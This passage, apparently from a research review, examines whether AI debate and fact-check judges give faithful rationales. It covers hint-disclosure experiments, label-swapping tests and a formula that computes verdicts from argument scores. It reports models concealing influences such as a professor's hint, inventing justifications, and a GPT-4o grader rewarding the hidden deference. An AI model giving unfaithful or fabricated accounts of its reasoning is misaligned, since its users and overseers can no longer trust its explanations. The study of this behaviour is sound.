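Across 12 openly available models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was faithful 73% of the time and Magistral-Small only 26%. On average, the models were faithful 24% of the time on code, 28% on mathematics and 70% on legal questions. Han, Lee and Do suggest that a model has to repair an error to finish a calculation and often does so without stating the correction, while a legal question leaves room for several defensible lines of argument. If they are right, debate judges' rationales may be more faithful on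 political claims than on proofs, but no one seems to have run this test on debate judges.

More accurate models were not reliably more faithful. After adjusting for the model and the task, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Training that rewards correct answers may reduce faithfulness. Adding it to models already trained on worked examples lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. So DebateCV's gain in accuracy after fine-tuning is no reason to think its rationales became more faithful to its decisions.

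### Do models disclose what influenced them?

Another approach is to add an influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models such as GPT-3.5 followed hints in the prompt but gave unrelated reasons for their answers.

Chua and Evans repeated this test with reasoning models. They added a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model switched to D. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. The three reasoning models mentioned the influence less often when it was a long argument for one option, which is the closest of the tests to a debate. They did so 16%, 34% and 47% of the time. When a user asked "Are you sure?", models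 that changed their answers almost never gave the question as the reason.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The overall rate was 69.7% when one AI model classified the responses and 82.6% with a different method, so small differences between studies mean little. Young reports that a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the hints were more explicit.

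By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suspects that models suppress mention of the hint. The prompt probably explains some of the gap, because it asked the model to select one option, and a short answer has little room for reasons. Either way, an organisation that publishes only the final rationale leaves out the text most likely to reveal an influence on the verdict.

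These rates are an imperfect measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. A debate judge is also supposed to be influenced by arguments, so a rationale that repeats the winning argument without adding "the Affirmative persuaded me" omits nothing important. Omitting the influence of a professor's opinion, the speaking order or another judge's vote is more serious, because the verdict then appears to rest on evidence.

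Asking a model afterwards why it reached a verdict may not reveal the real reason. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted a reason for leaving an item out of a list. When asked why the item was missing, models tended not to give that reason.

Training a judge on human ratings would teach it to write less faithful rationales if human raters have a preference similar to the one Chua and Evans found in GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o score pairs of responses in which the professor's opinion had changed the answer, and it preferred the responses that hid this. In one example, the response that admitted deferring to the professor scored 0 and the one with an invented justification scored 9.

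### Giving the writer the wrong label

High ratings like those for the Corrector's rationales also need testing. In a proposed *wrong-label test*, a writer model would produce two rationales for each of 100 debates with known labels, one for the right label and one for a wrong label. Different people would rate the two rationales for each debate, without knowing how they were produced.

If 90% of the rationales for right labels and 90% of those for wrong labels get a high rating, the ratings don't help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. A checker whose verdicts are right 70% of the time would also be right on 70% of its highly rated verdicts. If only 45% of the wrong-label rationales got a high rating, that second figure would rise to 82%. With 100 rationales of each kind, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about eight points, so the test could miss a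 small difference. Even if the rates are equal, the ratings could be useful for measuring how faithful the rationales are to the debate.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports a related experiment without human raters. Five small models judged which of two summaries was better, given true, false or meaningless labels about where each summary came from. The models rewrote their explanations heavily when the labels changed, even when the summaries and the verdict stayed the same. Some of this may be harmless rewording, but the changes in verdict are harder to dismiss. Models that judged with false labels and then saw the true ones changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time.

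Asking the models to reason through set criteria before deciding barely helped (76% to 82%). The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the models had to write notes with quotations first, then score the summaries from those notes alone. DebateCV does not restrict its verdicts this way.

### Calculating the verdict from the arguments

A stricter solution is to take the verdict away from the language model. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, have a model write arguments for and against a claim, and a second model score each argument from 0 to 1. A fixed formula does the rest:

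strength of the claim = 0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A),

where S is the combined force of the supporting arguments and A that of the attacking ones. Two supporting arguments with scores s₁ and s₂ have a combined force of 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂), and further arguments add further factors. The claim is true if its strength is at least 2/3, false if it is at most 1/3, and otherwise uncertain.

With invented scores for the Nigerian claim, the 2020 estimate supports it with 0.8, the 2008 figure attacks it with 0.3, and the dispute over what counts as urban attacks it with 0.2. Then S is 0.8, A is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, and the strength is 0.68, so the verdict is "true". Anyone can run the deletion test by hand. Without the 2020 estimate, the strength falls to 0.28 and the verdict becomes "false". The rationale is the calculation itself, so it can't misrepresent how the arguments produced the verdict.

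This has little effect on accuracy. On 750 claims split evenly between true, false and uncertain, the best version was right 67.7% of the time and the best model that answered directly 65.9%. On claims from AVeriTeC, a different version averaged 47.1% across the three labels and the best direct model 48.5%. Both differences could be due to chance. With a second underlying model, Gemma, the calculated verdicts trailed direct answers by four points on AVeriTeC. These scores aren't comparable with DebateCV's, because the system retrieved no evidence and Freedman and colleagues left out the claims labelled "not enough evidence".

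Readers still have to trust the arguments and their scores. Without retrieved evidence, an argument can be false, and a decisive one can be missing. If the 2008 figure scored 0.4 instead of 0.3, the strength of the Nigerian claim would be 0.64 and the verdict would be "uncertain". Rewording an argument typically moved its score by about 0.11 with an untrained scorer and 0.07 to 0.09 with the trained ones, so rewording alone could change a close verdict. Repetition can also add unwarranted strength. The prompt asks for unique arguments, but the formula doesn't correct for duplicates, so five versions of one weak argument, each scoring 0.3, would have a combined force of 0.83.

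The language model's hidden leanings can also affect the verdict before the calculation starts. When Freedman and colleagues gave every argument the same score of 0.5, so that only the number on each side mattered, the system was still right on 55.5% of the 750 claims, compared with a third for guessing. The number of arguments the writer model produced for each side evidently reflected its leanings, and the calculation doesn't explain why it produced three for a claim and one against. The scorer could similarly give high scores to any argument for a claim it already rates as true. Researchers could check this by replacing an argument with an irrelevant sentence and seeing whether the score falls.
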